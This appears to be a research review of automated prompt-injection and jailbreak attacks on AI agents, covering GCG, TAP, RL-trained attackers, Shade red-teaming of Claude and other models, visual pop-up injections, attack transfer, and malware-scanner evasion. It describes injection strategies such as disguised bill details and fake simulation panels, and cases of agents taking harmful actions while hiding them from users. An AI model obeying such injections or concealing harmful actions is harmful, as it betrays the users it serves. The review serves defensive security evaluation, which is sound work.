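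On GPT-5, universal TAP searches broke 30% of pairs within four runs, while single-task TAP broke about 14%. A "run" here must mean all six trials of an injection, because with an average success rate of 4.7%, four single trials per pair could break at most 19% of the pairs. The attacker behind the 30% figure therefore had up to 24 trials per pair. Single-task TAP succeeded in about a third of trials on the pairs it broke, and universal TAP in about a sixth.

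GPT-5 often stopped to ask the user a question, even when the injection included instructions not to. AgentDojo has no simulated user to answer, so the attack failed. A real user might have spotted the problem or told the agent to go ahead. In one case, the injection was disguised as payment details on a bill. GPT-5 noted that the account number looked odd and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan.

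### The gradient, the judge and the attacker model

In the Slack and Workspace tests where random token choices did at least as well as GCG's gradient, they also raised the share of pairs broken at least once from about 50% to 67%. The random version didn't need the gradient, but it still needed the target's token probabilities because it measured the loss for each candidate and kept the best. Hofer and colleagues think the loss changes too irregularly from one token to another for the gradient to be a useful guide. They suggest that extra computing power may be better used to start new searches than to run longer ones.

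TAP's judge missed no real successes but passed many failed attacks. On Qwen3-4B, its accuracy was 53.1% and its precision (the share of passed attacks that had worked) was 52.3%, which implies that it passed about 98% of the attacks. It could hardly have helped TAP choose among attacks like these, though it may have been more useful earlier in the search, when more candidates were poor. On GPT-5, it passed about 20% of attacks.

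The choice of attacker model mattered much more for universal attacks than for single-task ones.

| TAP search and target | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task, Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Universal, Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Single-task, GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Universal, GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

With the weaker attacker, universal TAP did worse on Qwen3-4B than universal GCG, which reached 24.1%. So the finding that TAP beats GCG depends partly on which model writes TAP's attacks. A tester who had only GPT-5-mini would also have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune to universal injections.

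Some of these failures came from the attacker model's safety training. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection, and sometimes wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues described the work as a defensive security test and gave refusals the lowest score. Among searches that found no successful attack, empty injections fell from 37% to 2%, but written refusals rose from 10% to 21%. Reports of unsuccessful searches should therefore include how often the attacker model attempted an attack.

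### New tasks and new models

An injection can transfer to a new task on the same model, or to a new model. Universal TAP transferred well to new tasks. On Qwen3-4B, its success rate fell only slightly in Travel, which was not used in the search. Universal GCG lost more of its effectiveness.

Universal TAP fell to 0% in Travel on GPT-5, and Hofer and colleagues conclude that the injections had overfitted to the training settings. Travel may also be harder to attack on GPT-5, and a new search there would help separate the two explanations.

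*Learning to Inject* found a similar limit on transfer with the trained attacker RL-Hammer, which was trained on 114 banking tasks against GPT-5-nano. In a test of eight pairs on the same model, RL-Hammer succeeded on both banking pairs and on none of the six from other settings.

A held-out test can fail to show whether an attack works on new tasks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* describes the split that comes with RL-Hammer's code, which randomly divides the 510 combinations of 17 user tasks and 30 attacker instructions. Nearly every task and instruction in the test set will also appear in training, so the test measures success on new combinations of familiar tasks and instructions.

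To test transfer between models, Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
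| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The source rates are higher than in the main results because the researchers selected strings that had worked. The universal strings kept about three-quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, and the single-task strings about 40%. Requiring a string to work on many tasks may have favoured patterns that several Qwen models share. Size alone can't explain the failures elsewhere, because the strings still worked on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger than the source. But all the strings came from one small model, and a search on several models at once might have produced strings that transferred more widely.

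### Google's attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind had adapted TAP to prompt injection a year earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a set of attacks that Google runs continuously against new versions of Gemini. In the published tests, the attacker tries to make the agent email out a private detail, such as a passport number, or copy it into a shared calendar entry. The attacker doesn't know the detail or the earlier conversation, so the search scores each injection on batches of invented conversations. The researchers then test the injection on new conversations.

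TAP's 1-to-10 judge did not work well here because it was unclear whether a partly successful attack was worth developing. For example, an agent might send the email but write "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the passport number. Shi and colleagues replaced the judge's score with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the agent's output into the intended tool call. A call that lacks only the passport number then scores better than an unrelated reply. Hofer and colleagues kept a judge but told it to reward any step towards the goal. Nobody has compared the two solutions directly.

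Google also dropped GCG after early tests. The attack that replaced it adds random tokens to the injection and keeps those that make the tool call the attacker wants more likely. This fits the later finding that random choices did at least as well as the gradient. In a third attack, called actor-critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the estimated probability of success.

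The table shows the success rate of the best injection from each search. The private detail is a passport number. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against earlier versions, including attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
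| Actor-critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random tokens | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

These rates are not comparable with AgentDojo's, because they measure the success of the best injection found, on a goal that takes a single tool call. In the table, training almost eliminated the random-token attack but had much less effect on attacks in ordinary language. The tool used in training doesn't explain this pattern. TAP remained strong on the unseen calendar tool, but the other two attacks lost more of their success there than on email.

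Before running new searches, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing old injections on Gemini 2.5. The prompts succeeded 18% of the time, down from 92% on Gemini 2.0. The researchers say they would have overestimated the newer model's robustness without new searches.

A new search isn't always a stronger test than reusing old injections. Shi and colleagues also added eight separate defences to Gemini 2.0 and ran three attacks against each. Searching against the defended model did at least as well as reusing old injections in 16 of the 24 cases, but the old injections did better in the other eight. In those cases, the defence may have made the score too noisy for the search to follow without removing the weakness. A tester who has old injections should try those too.

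The strongest combination was Gemini 2.5 with a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning is probably too tailored to this simple scenario, and that it could block users who want the agent to share information with someone they trust.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

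AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, trains a small model to write a suffix of up to 30 tokens. It adds the suffix to a fixed human-written injection and gets at most 260 queries per task pair. It was compared with fixed templates that got no such search, so some of AutoInject's advantage comes from having more tries. A fairer comparison is with a search that makes random changes to the best suffix so far, using the same scoring and number of queries.

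| Target | Best fixed template | Random changes | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

Training added only three percentage points to the success rate on GPT-4.1-nano but more than doubled it on GPT-5-nano. The part of the reward that compares each suffix with the best so far also had a larger effect on GPT-5-nano. In a separate test on banking tasks, removing it cut success from 98% to 95% on GPT-4.1-nano and from 37% to 25% on GPT-5-nano.

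AutoInject's reported lead over TAP is less convincing. On Qwen3-4B, the paper gives 42.5% for AutoInject and 36.6% for TAP, but the TAP figure comes from runs with GPT-5-mini as the attacker. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP reached 44.6%. The two papers' figures also seem to be calculated differently. AutoInject's 42.5% is exactly 34 of 80 pairs, which suggests one result per pair after a whole search, while TAP's figure averages repeated trials of finished injections.

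AutoInject also found a family of nonsense suffixes built around one repeated word. The best suffix worked on 70 of the 949 task pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only two against GPT-5-nano. The researchers think the suffixes may have come from examples in the attacker's own prompt.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) report some difficulty reproducing AutoInject's results with nonsense suffixes, while readable injections written by hand succeeded 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets. The researchers gave their own attacker readable examples instead. Their experiment differed from the AgentDojo one in that the target received a single message and the attacker only wanted its reply to begin with a certain word. Still, the result suggests that the examples in an attacker's prompt can matter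 as much as the training method.

Shah and colleagues used their trained attacker to compare two defences on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. One trains the model to give the same output with and without an injection, and the other trains its internal activations to match. Against one set of fixed attacks, output training did much better: attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for activation training. Against the trained attacker, the order reversed, and attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against activation training. A developer who relied on the fixed attacks would have chosen the defence that did worse against an adaptive attacker.

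The same training method can produce quite different attacks depending on the defence. *Heads of Security* (2026) gives examples from RL-Hammer attackers trained against two defences. The attacker trained against SecAlign succeeded with long injections that repeated the requested action. The one trained against the paper's own defence wrote shorter injections, saying that permission had already been granted, and these failed. The examples cover only two goals, so they illustrate how the search adapts but don't show which wording works best.

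### Images and pop-ups that redirect an agent

An attacker can also plant instructions in the pictures or screenshots an agent looks at. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) alter a picture so that several surrogate image encoders represent it like a generated picture of the attacker's task. They combine this with GCG text and instructions hidden in outside documents. However, their attacker also changes the user's typed command, which someone who controls only a web page can't do.

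*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker control of a pop-up and the page it leads to. The pop-up might ask the agent to sign in again or confirm that it is human. The screenshot doesn't show that the button leads to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download. In the adaptive version, a language model rewrites the pop-up and changes the page backgrounds for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

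The researchers tested two agents that used Qwen3-VL-8B, one that receives only screenshots and a browser agent that also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on each agent.

Most of that success did not come from adaptation. The original pop-ups worked 92% of the time on the undefended screenshot agent and 89% on the browser agent. With defences in place, they still averaged about 78% and 81%. Adaptation made a large difference only where a defence had been working:

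| Defence | Agent | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| SnapGuard | Browser | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshot | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Browser | 70.4% | 74.1% |

SnapGuard's alarms came almost entirely from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the attacker could alter by changing the background. In-Context Defense shows the agent examples of suspicious pages and safe responses. DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task, which is harder to evade by changing a page's appearance, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of the browser agent's 60 runs on harmless pages.

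The adapted pages transferred well to agents using two other models, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. Unlike GCG strings, they contain readable requests that any capable web agent can understand. The original pop-ups might have done nearly as well on those agents, so the result is weak evidence that the adaptations themselves transferred.

Several defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older set, which stated the malicious task openly. The pop-ups that got through looked like a normal part of using a website, much as the injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of a document.

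Zhang and colleagues then retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0% on the screenshot agent and from 87% to 0% on the browser agent. The starting rates match those for the original pop-ups, so the test doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against a new search. The detector also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups with the screenshot agent and 77% with the browser agent, up from about 1% before retraining.

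## One agent tested in coding, computer use and browsing

Academic studies of prompt injection tend to test one kind of agent, as Hofer and colleagues did with their versions of GCG and TAP. Companies that build large models also test a single model on several surfaces (settings such as coding, operating a desktop or browsing the web). Such tests could show whether one attacker works equally well on all of them, but in Anthropic's most detailed results, the attacker changed along with the surface.

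### Shade and the browser red-teamers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers all three surfaces. In coding and computer use, the attacker was Gray Swan's Shade, which had 200 attempts per scenario. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and lessons from human attackers, and refines its attacks as it interacts with the model.

The preparation differed from surface to surface:

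- Coding: Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran the same attacker, without retraining it, against the newer models on the same 40 scenarios.
- Computer use: Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly on the 14 test scenarios.
- Browsing: professional red-teamers supplied the attacks instead of Shade, with 10 attempts in each of 129 environments. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always comes across the attack, and a program checked whether it had worked.

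The table shows attempt-level ASR with extended reasoning ("thinking") on and without Anthropic's extra safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 5 in coding and computer use, but in browsing it did almost as badly as the older Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in coding and browsing, but the highest of the three newer models in computer use.

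The browser tests used different attackers, different scenarios and a different number of tries from the computer-use tests, so Mythos 5's 36-fold higher rate in the browser doesn't show that browsing is 36 times as risky. Comparisons within a column are safer, because all four models faced the same test. The red-teamers can't simply have been better attackers than Shade, because Sonnet 5's rate was lower in the browser than in computer use. Mythos 5 may be vulnerable when browsing in general, or vulnerable to the kind of attack these red-teamers wrote. A tester could separate the two explanations by running Shade in the browser and giving the red-teamers the coding scenarios.

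Attempts are also not equivalent across settings. Reflection, another AI company that uses Shade, points out in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Shade deliberately explores many paths that lead nowhere. Against Mythos 5 in coding, 36 of 8,000 attempts succeeded. All 36 were in 8 of the 40 scenarios, and about 2% of the attempts in those 8 succeeded. In the browser, attacks succeeded in 71 of the 129 environments, and about 54% of the attempts in those 71 succeeded.

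If every browser attempt had the same independent 29.7% chance of success, ten tries in each environment would have broken about 125 environments. The successful attacks were concentrated in fewer environments, as they were for Opus 5 in coding. An attack might also usually work in one environment and never in another if the red-teamers brought finished attacks instead of searching for new ones.

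Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, supports this reading. It reports that the browser attacks in a revised set of 110 environments were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. The July set probably had the same origin. If so, the browsing column largely measures input transfer from Opus 4.7, and a low rate may partly reflect how much a model differs from Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8, the next release in that line, had the highest rate.

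### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

By September, Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade for coding by training it longer on a more varied set of attacks. It still trained on the 40 scenarios used for the final score. Anthropic ran both versions, and the table again shows attempt-level ASR with thinking on. These runs left out the probes that inspect tool results for injections but kept other filters, which can hand a request to an older model.

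| Model | Coding, older Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison, because none of its requests in the older coding test went to another model. On the same scenarios, the stronger attacker raised the attack success rate about 65-fold, from 0.3% to 19.5%, and the number of broken scenarios from 7 to 36. With the older Shade, success rates for Sonnet 5 differed by at most about eightfold between any two surfaces.

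Tests with the older attacker had also made Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 look about equally safe in coding, with attack success rates of 0.56% and 0.31% in July. The stronger Shade succeeded on 91% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19% against Sonnet 5.

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the agent's set-up, can't practise on the exact task, and risks detection with every try. But the older Shade had the same advantages, including 200 attempts and practice on the test scenarios, so its low success rates came at least partly from its being a weaker attacker, not from a more realistic threat model.

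The most striking figure in the July table, a 29.7% success rate for browser attacks on Mythos 5, also fell. In September, the rate was 6.0% on Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had changed the set of environments and turned on more filters between the two tests, and it doesn't say how much each change contributed.

### When an older model answers

Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking filters on. When the filter for cybersecurity content fires, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened so often in the coding tests that most of the Fable 5.1 results there are really results for Opus 4.8:

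| Coding test of Fable 5.1 | Share answered by Opus 4.8 | Success when Opus 4.8 answered | Successes when Fable 5.1 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | 95% | 9.8% | 0 of 369 |
| Stronger Shade | About 64% | About 88% | 0 of 2,826 |

(The 88% follows from the published totals.)

Whether Fable 5.1 is robust in coding depends on whether the target is the whole system or the model alone. The stronger Shade broke the whole system, which is what users get, on 57% of attempts. The model alone had no failures in either test, but it answered only the requests that the filter didn't send to Opus 4.8. An injection that tells a coding agent to do something malicious may well look like cybersecurity content, so the filter could have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones.

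This arrangement might help an attacker, who could add text about hacking to a file so that the weaker model reads it. Anthropic doesn't report testing that, though it says it is working on how its filters interact. With the injection probes on, the stronger Shade's success rate against the Fable 5.1 system fell from 57% to 13%, although it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

The switch also explains why Opus 5 appeared to get worse against the older Shade, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in the September test. Weighting the two models' July rates by their shares of those requests gives about 4.2%, which is more than enough to account for the rise.

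In the browser, only 11% of Fable 5.1's sessions switched to Opus 4.8, but they accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of the sessions that switched, compared with under 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself.

Reused test software caused another error. Gray Swan found that the newer Claude models had been thinking in runs labelled "without thinking", because Anthropic had changed the default setting of its interface and the test software didn't set the option explicitly. After the correction, the success rate against Opus 5 in computer use without thinking was 3.57%, up from the 0.39% reported in July. Based on the July figures, thinking had seemed to make little difference to Opus 5 in computer use. The software had run normally, so nothing in its output would have shown that the configuration was wrong.

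### The same contestants on several surfaces

The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe comes closer to holding the attacker constant. The same pool of 464 participants attacked models in three settings: coding, computer use, and tool use, where an agent works through software tools for tasks such as shopping or banking. The success rates were:

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempt-level ASR |
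|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, a much smaller spread than in either of Anthropic's tables. This comparison also has problems, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and three models couldn't be tested in computer use since they don't accept images.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, also did worse in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%). Dziemian and colleagues call Opus 4.5 the only model that was not weakest in tool use, but their figures show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was another. Testers seemingly can't assume that the settings will rank in the same order of risk for a new model.

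In most scenarios, including the one about urgent emails, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action, its reply also met the success conditions about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5. Dividing the overall success rates by these shares suggests that Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus in about 2%. Gemini was therefore about 8 times as likely as Opus to take the action, but 17 times as likely to take it and hide it from the user.

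Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them by success rate in each setting. Only one strategy, joining a harmful shell command to a harmless one, ranked in the top three in more than one setting. An attacker that has learned what works against coding agents may therefore start with the wrong strategies on a desktop.

Some attacks did transfer between settings. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with only small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. No setting had more than 18 scenarios, so the template must have worked in at least two settings. A single participant submitted all 63 successful versions. This was the most successful template in the competition, so it was not typical.

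### From strong models to weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks, unchanged, on all the models. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on 1% of tries against Claude Sonnet 4.5. They still succeeded on 25% to 64% of tries against other vulnerable models.

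They suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits a general weakness in how models follow instructions, while cruder tricks can work on a weak model. The competition format may also have contributed, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may therefore have been adapted from ones that had already beaten the other models. The sample of forty-four is also small.

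Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and the red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's tests, both were then used against newer models that were mostly more robust, and the competition attacks transferred poorly in that direction. Shade could adjust its attempts to the new model, so the change put it at less of a disadvantage than a fixed list of attacks. But a developer reusing old attacks will probably get more from the few that broke its most robust model than from many that broke weak ones.

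### Competition attacks compared with Shade

Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark. The version in the September system card has 1,804 attacks, chosen partly because they transferred well between models. Many of the attacks were tailored to the models that contestants targeted, so those models tend to do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't in those competitions.

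The benchmark and Shade rank coding and computer use in opposite orders. For Fable 5.1, the chance that at least one of 15 benchmark attacks succeeds is 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. With the older Shade, 9.26% of single attempts succeeded in coding and only 0.07% in computer use. Where a developer would look for problems therefore depends on which of the two they use.

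The contrast is sharper for requests switched to older models, because much the same target had very different failure rates depending on the test. During the benchmark, older models answered 1,653 of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Most of these were coding requests, which Opus 4.8 answered. Only one attack succeeded (0.06%). In the Shade coding tests, Opus 4.8 failed on about 10% of the requests from the older attacker and about 88% of those from the stronger one. The scenarios also differed, so the attacker doesn't account for all of the variation.

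### Shade on another company's model

Gray Swan has also run Shade against Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, under two threat models. In one, Shade played a user asking for help with weapons, hacking, propaganda or other harm. In the other, it planted instructions in content that an agent read. The two threat models needed different scenarios and success checks. For requests about biological weapons, for example, a judge awarded points for each part of a usable answer, and an attack needed 13 out of 18 points to succeed. An injection succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

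According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, few individual attempts succeeded in any area. Shade found at least one working attack in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most of the scenarios for hacking, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. The software carried over to both threat models, but the results don't show that Shade was an equally strong attacker in each. The differences in success may therefore reflect Shade as much as Beam.

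Reflection had also tested Beam with one fixed injection in its own version of AgentDojo. The injection succeeded 3.1% of the time, and 0.3% after Reflection added a short instruction to treat anything a tool returns as data. Reflection notes that this test measures resistance to a single attack that can't adapt. Shade's injection tests used other scenarios, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.3% would have had little reason to expect that a persistent search could succeed in most of Shade's scenarios.

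The injection tests replayed 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. Gray Swan ran each session up to the point where the agent would read the planted text, inserted an attack written by Shade, and let Beam continue. A model that takes over a session started by another model can behave oddly, which may help or hinder the attack. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against Claude models, so Beam could look safer than Claude only because Shade was never trained against Beam. Reflection warns against comparing models on these results.

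## Which properties of a target predict whether a general method works

A tester with a working harness and a new target wants to know, before spending the budget, whether the old search method is likely to find anything. A well-known result in search theory seems discouraging because it implies that no method is better than any other in general.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores. A problem f is any rule that gives each candidate a score. A search method a tries m different candidates, choosing each one in light of the scores so far, and ends up with a list of scores d. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, they prove that

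Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible problem f and give each the same weight. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores found therefore has the same average for both methods. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than random guessing on the rest.

Suppose an attacker has three prompts, A, B and C, and each either works or fails on a given target. That allows eight possible targets. Each prompt works on four of them, and at least one of any two prompts works on six. If A fails, the attacker learns nothing about which prompt to try next, because B and C each work on two of the four targets where A fails.

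Now suppose A and B are paraphrases, and on any real target either both work or neither does. Only four possible targets remain. Trying A and then C breaks three of them, while trying A and then B breaks two, so the first method is now better.

Igel and Toussaint show in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that, if all the problems in a set are equally likely, the no-free-lunch theorem holds only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another problem in the set. The four targets fail this test. One of them yields to A and B but not C, and swapping its results for B and C would give a target that treats the paraphrases A and B differently, which is not in the set.

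Very few sets of problems pass the test. With eight candidates that each work or fail, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 511 sets that pass, out of about 10⁷⁷. That count doesn't show that real problems fall outside the 511, so Igel and Toussaint also prove that a set fails if neighbouring candidates can never differ by the full range of scores. Their *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* extends the exact conditions to problems that are not equally likely.

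Wolpert and Macready warn that structure in a problem is a reason to prefer a method only if the method uses that structure. This warning still applies, even though *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that many researchers have concluded the no-free-lunch theorem has little practical consequence. For example, PAIR's attacker model uses a great deal of knowledge about how language models respond to persuasion, which helps against other chatbots but not against targets that don't process natural language.

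### Six properties to check

The table lists six properties that should help a general method work, with an easy way to measure each and the kind of evidence that supports it. No published study seems to have varied all six on the same targets, so there is no good basis for combining them into a single score.

| Property | Quick measurement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The target reads language through a model like those already attacked | Compare responses to about 50 known jailbreaks | Causal for input transfer; for method transfer, it only fits the cases |
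| Feedback is graded | Make 100 small changes and see how the score moves | Causal for one training method; mixed elsewhere |
| Validity rules are loose | Make 100 random edits and count the valid results | Causal |
| Few steps separate input from harm | Start the target at each step in turn | Causal for the choice of route; the number of steps only fits the cases |
| The tester can check success reliably | Label 100 outcomes by hand | Causal for the reported rate |
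| The attacker is capable relative to the target | Compare exam scores, then run a pilot with two attackers | Causal for the choice of attacker; correlational for capability |

### A shared language model

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text similarly. They used 20 open models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt inside each model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped.

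No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. High similarity is therefore a good sign that attacks will transfer, but they may still transfer when similarity is low. The similarity measure ignores rotations of the internal representation, but these should matter less for text attacks than for soft prompts.

Angell and colleagues then raised the similarity deliberately by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on Gemma-2-27B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with Qwen's own refusals. The similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Prompts that were strong jailbreaks on the retrained Qwen then worked better on Gemma, and so did new GCG suffixes. Gemma had not changed, so Qwen must have become a better surrogate.

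This is causal evidence that training a surrogate to imitate the target improves input transfer. It is weaker evidence that similarity is the reason, because imitation also changes other things, and the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity.

Two models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 one-billion-parameter models using 25 collections of training data. They repeated the initial training three times on each collection and gave every model the same kind of safety training. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

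These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between models from the same initial training run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other model in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

Attacks that worked on one model still worked fairly well on a model from another training run on the same data. The 10% of prompts that most often broke the first model broke the second about 93% as often. A tester could therefore find that most of the good attacks still work even if their ranking changes. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment on large ones.

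In the same data, Chang and colleagues could identify a model's initial training run from 75 candidates 98% of the time, using 50 random prompts. A tester might use this method to check whether a private model descends from a public one, although it may work less well when the two have had different safety training. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) also compares models by their behaviour. It found that defences tuned on a few representative models gave most of the benefit of tuning a separate defence for each model.

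### Graded feedback

A yes-or-no score doesn't show how close a failed attack came to succeeding. A malware detector, for example, typically calculates a probability and then applies a threshold, as *PhantomCall* (2026) describes, so an attacker who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the last edit helped.

A tester can sometimes build a graded score out of yes-or-no answers. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) did this in *DroidBreaker*. They attacked the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, which runs a file through about 70 of them, and used the number that flagged an app as the score. With only 10 queries per app, the average share of scanners flagging an app fell from 27% to 13%. Signing the app with a new certificate alone lowered it to 22%, so the other changes account for about two-thirds of the drop. They didn't run the same search with a yes-or-no score, which would have isolated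 the benefit of grading.

Studies that changed the feedback had mixed results. In *Learning to Inject*, removing the reward's comparison with the best attack so far reduced success, especially on the harder target. But changing PAIR's judge barely affected the number of requests for which PAIR found a jailbreak. PAIR's attacker also reads the target's replies, which may be more informative than the score.

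A finely graded score can still be useless if it changes erratically. GCG's loss has many possible values, yet on agents its gradient did no better than random token choices. The quick measurement should therefore check whether small changes to the input usually produce small changes in the score.

Developers can also see scores that attackers can't. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* that automated attacks often need the model's output as a signal, and someone who plants text on a web page may never see that output. If a search depends on graded feedback to work in the laboratory, the tester should repeat it with the feedback a real attacker would have.

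### Validity rules

Almost any string is a valid message to a chatbot, but most random changes to a program break it. Drebin, a detector for Android malware, turns an app into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a certain web address. A gradient can show which features to change, but not how to change the app, because many apps can have the same features and some combinations of features may match no working app.

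Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. They argue that anyone designing such an attack should state four things:

- which edits the attacker can make
- which behaviour the edited object must keep
- how plausible it must look to a person
- which clean-up steps, such as removing unused code, it must survive

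Edits also have side effects. In an example from Scano and colleagues, removing the feature that most affects the detector unavoidably adds another that cancels the gain, so a smaller edit works better.

Pierazzi and colleagues made their edits by transplanting code from harmless apps. When Scano and colleagues ran the published software against Drebin, it built only 4 of 100 apps. They fixed two faults in how it inserted code, then tested the resulting apps in increasing depth. The table also shows results for the earlier attack ADE and for their own method, DroidBreaker.

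| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors | Kept its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code transplants, as published | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
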